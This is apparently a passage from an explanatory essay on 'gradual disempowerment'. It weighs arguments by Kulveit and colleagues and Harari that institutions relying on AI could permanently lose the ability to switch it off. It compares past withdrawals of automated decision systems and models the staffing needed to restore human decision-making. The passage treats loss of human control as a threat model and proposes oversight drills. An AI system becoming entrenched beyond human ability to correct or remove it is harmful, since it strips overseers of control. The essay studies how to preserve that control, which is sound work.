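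Kulveit and colleagues answer several objections, including that technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If it does, a displaced caseworker can't simply move to a harder job that software is unable to do.

Another objection is that people would notice and organise resistance. The paper argues that companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. It also argues that the state, the economy and culture would probably not keep one another in check. If a government supported unemployed citizens with money from AI, for example, citizens would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

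Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, banned advertising and forbade smoking in offices, so the example is good evidence that an industry can long delay a response to known harm, but weaker evidence that control can be lost permanently. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that tobacco companies never did the work of the officials who regulated them, as AI might.

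Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and they don't think it is especially hard, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for close oversight to be effective. The disagreement is partly about cost. Supervision is a competitive advantage if it reduces expensive mistakes, but a disadvantage if it mostly causes delay.

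Competition also affects some institutions much more than others. A bank can lose borrowers to a faster rival, and an army can lose a war. A benefits office has no rival, because a claimant can't apply for the same benefit elsewhere. At most, a finance ministry compares its cost per claim with that of other offices. A parliament can ease that pressure by paying for human review, so this step of the argument is weakest for benefits offices, where a wrong refusal does some of the most serious harm.

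The evidence for permanence is therefore mostly indirect. People might lose the means to reverse a change through a series of steps that are each plausible, but no country has gone through the whole series. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. The lack of a plan would be alarming if the process were under way, but it isn't evidence that the process has started.

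### Switching off one system or all of them

Harari reaches a similar conclusion without the economic argument. He told Noema that technology companies could shut down a dangerous AI "only on a very small scale". In his view, people can stop a single program that tries to launch a missile, but once billions of AI bureaucrats work in hospitals, schools and armies, nobody can shut down all those institutions to get rid of them. He compared the idea that companies could do so to coal and oil companies promising, a century ago, to stop the Industrial Revolution if it caused pollution.

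The comparison is convincing about shutting everything down at once, because no country could have closed all its factories. But countries did ban leaded petrol, close coal-fired power stations and make factories filter their smoke, while industry carried on. They often acted decades late, and some of the damage remains. This suggests that governments can remove particular dangerous uses of a technology they can't do without, at least if somebody can identify the use and offer a replacement.

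Administrative AI would be harder to remove if many offices depended on the same supplier. Suppose 40 agencies use one language model and an auditor finds that it misreads a common type of payslip. Any one agency could stop using the model by itself, but if all 40 stopped in the same month, they would compete for the same temporary staff and alternative supplier. An overseer should therefore ask how many other institutions would have to switch at the same time.

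### Systems that institutions withdrew

Several institutions in earlier examples did go back, or at least stopped letting the software decide alone. The table compares how they did it.

| System | How long it ran | Who stopped it | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's A-level model | Four days after results came out | The exams regulator, after protests | Teachers' grades, which it already held |
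| GRADE, for doctoral admissions in Texas | Seven years | The computer science department | Academics, who had continued to decide doubtful cases |
| Profiling in Polish job centres | About five years | The government, after criticism by auditors and a court ruling | Clerks, who had interviewed people for the program |
| MiDAS fraud findings in Michigan | About two years without human checks | The state agency, after television reports | Checks by employees, and later new software |

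These cases suggest that institutions can sometimes take decisions back from software. A different kind of body stopped the software in each case, so no single type of overseer seems essential.

The resources required differed just as much. Michigan's new software cost US$78 million, while Texas needed extra reviewing time. If GRADE saved 74% of that time, as its developers estimated, the same work would take nearly four times as long without it. A department can find those hours for one round of admissions a year, but a tax authority might not be able to find them for millions of returns.

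In three of the four cases, the people who took over had already been doing closely related work. In Michigan, the agency added human checks but kept using software. These cases suggest that an overseer should check who still does the work, though four cases are too few to prove a rule.

These cases also leave the argument of Kulveit and colleagues largely untested, because nobody had to rebuild a profession that had disappeared. Each system also had a single purpose, so managers knew exactly what they were switching off. A language model that sorts the post, summarises files and drafts letters has many small roles, and officials may discover some of them only when the work stops. But it works in ordinary language, so a trained official could take over any one of its tasks without learning a special code.

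### When inertia hinders withdrawal

The obstacles that delay new software can also keep old software in place. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of slow adoption, because it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. The same example shows how hard it is to abandon a system on which everything else depends. An agency that spent ten years connecting an AI system to its payments, archives and legal deadlines may need years to disconnect it.

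Hiring is probably the greatest difficulty. According to the Statecraft interview, it takes nine months to hire someone in the American federal government. Suppose the benefits office automates its decisions and keeps only 10 of its 50 officials, each of whom can decide 2,000 claims a year by hand. If a court then orders the office to stop using the model, those 10 can decide only 20,000 of the 100,000 claims that arrive each year, so the backlog grows by 80,000 a year. If it takes nine months to hire 40 people and six more to train them, 100,000 claims will be waiting when they start work.

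Even then the backlog will remain, because 50 officials can only keep up with new claims. With 10 more, the office would need another five years to clear it. A judge who knows this may let the office keep using the faulty model for a while, since stopping it at once could leave families without money for longer than a wrong decision would. The loss of staff would then have made the system hard to remove, even though the law allowed its removal.

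Suppose the office had kept 30 officials. Its backlog after 15 months would be half as large, at 50,000 claims. If an official costs €50,000 a year, the additional 20 cost €1 million a year, or €10 per claim. They could spend their time reviewing refusals and deciding a random sample of claims by hand. A finance ministry will still be tempted to cut them, because the benefit appears only if something goes wrong.

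Skilled staff can also become scarce before the software is ready to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, and employers have less reason to train them. A university might stop training admissions officers because it expects to buy a model in three years, then find that the model doesn't work and the experienced officers have retired.

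In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that automation becomes permanent largely because of this loss of expertise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) Once expertise falls below a certain level, he argues, rebuilding it competes for money with a system that already seems to do the job, so no sensible manager pays for it. In his model, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards.

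Those numbers deserve little weight, because they come from a simulation of a future nobody has observed. Sahoo's practical proposals don't depend on them. He would protect the budgets of some institutions and reserve certain important decisions for people, even though this is slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. A benefits office, for example, could require officials to decide a random 5% of claims without the model's help. In the office with 100,000 claims a year, that would be 5,000 claims, or the work of two and a half officials.

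An office that modernises slowly can also find it easier to go back, because it may still have its old forms, its original documents and staff who remember how to use them. AI itself might make going back easier too. The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026) discusses how AI could help policymakers simplify complicated regulations. If a ministry used it to cut 300 pages of benefit rules to 30, new officials would need less training, and the office could replace the software more quickly.

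An overseer can find out how hard it would be to stop using the software before anyone needs to. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and one office could do so with a yearly drill. For a week, a randomly chosen team decides real claims using only the original documents, and specialists check the results. Suppose each official decides eight claims a day with 4% errors in the first year, and five a day with 9% errors three years later. Going back would then require 60% more staff than at the start, and the office would make more than twice as many mistakes. If the claims have not become harder, the office is losing the ability to work without the software and should give its officials more practice before it cuts more posts.
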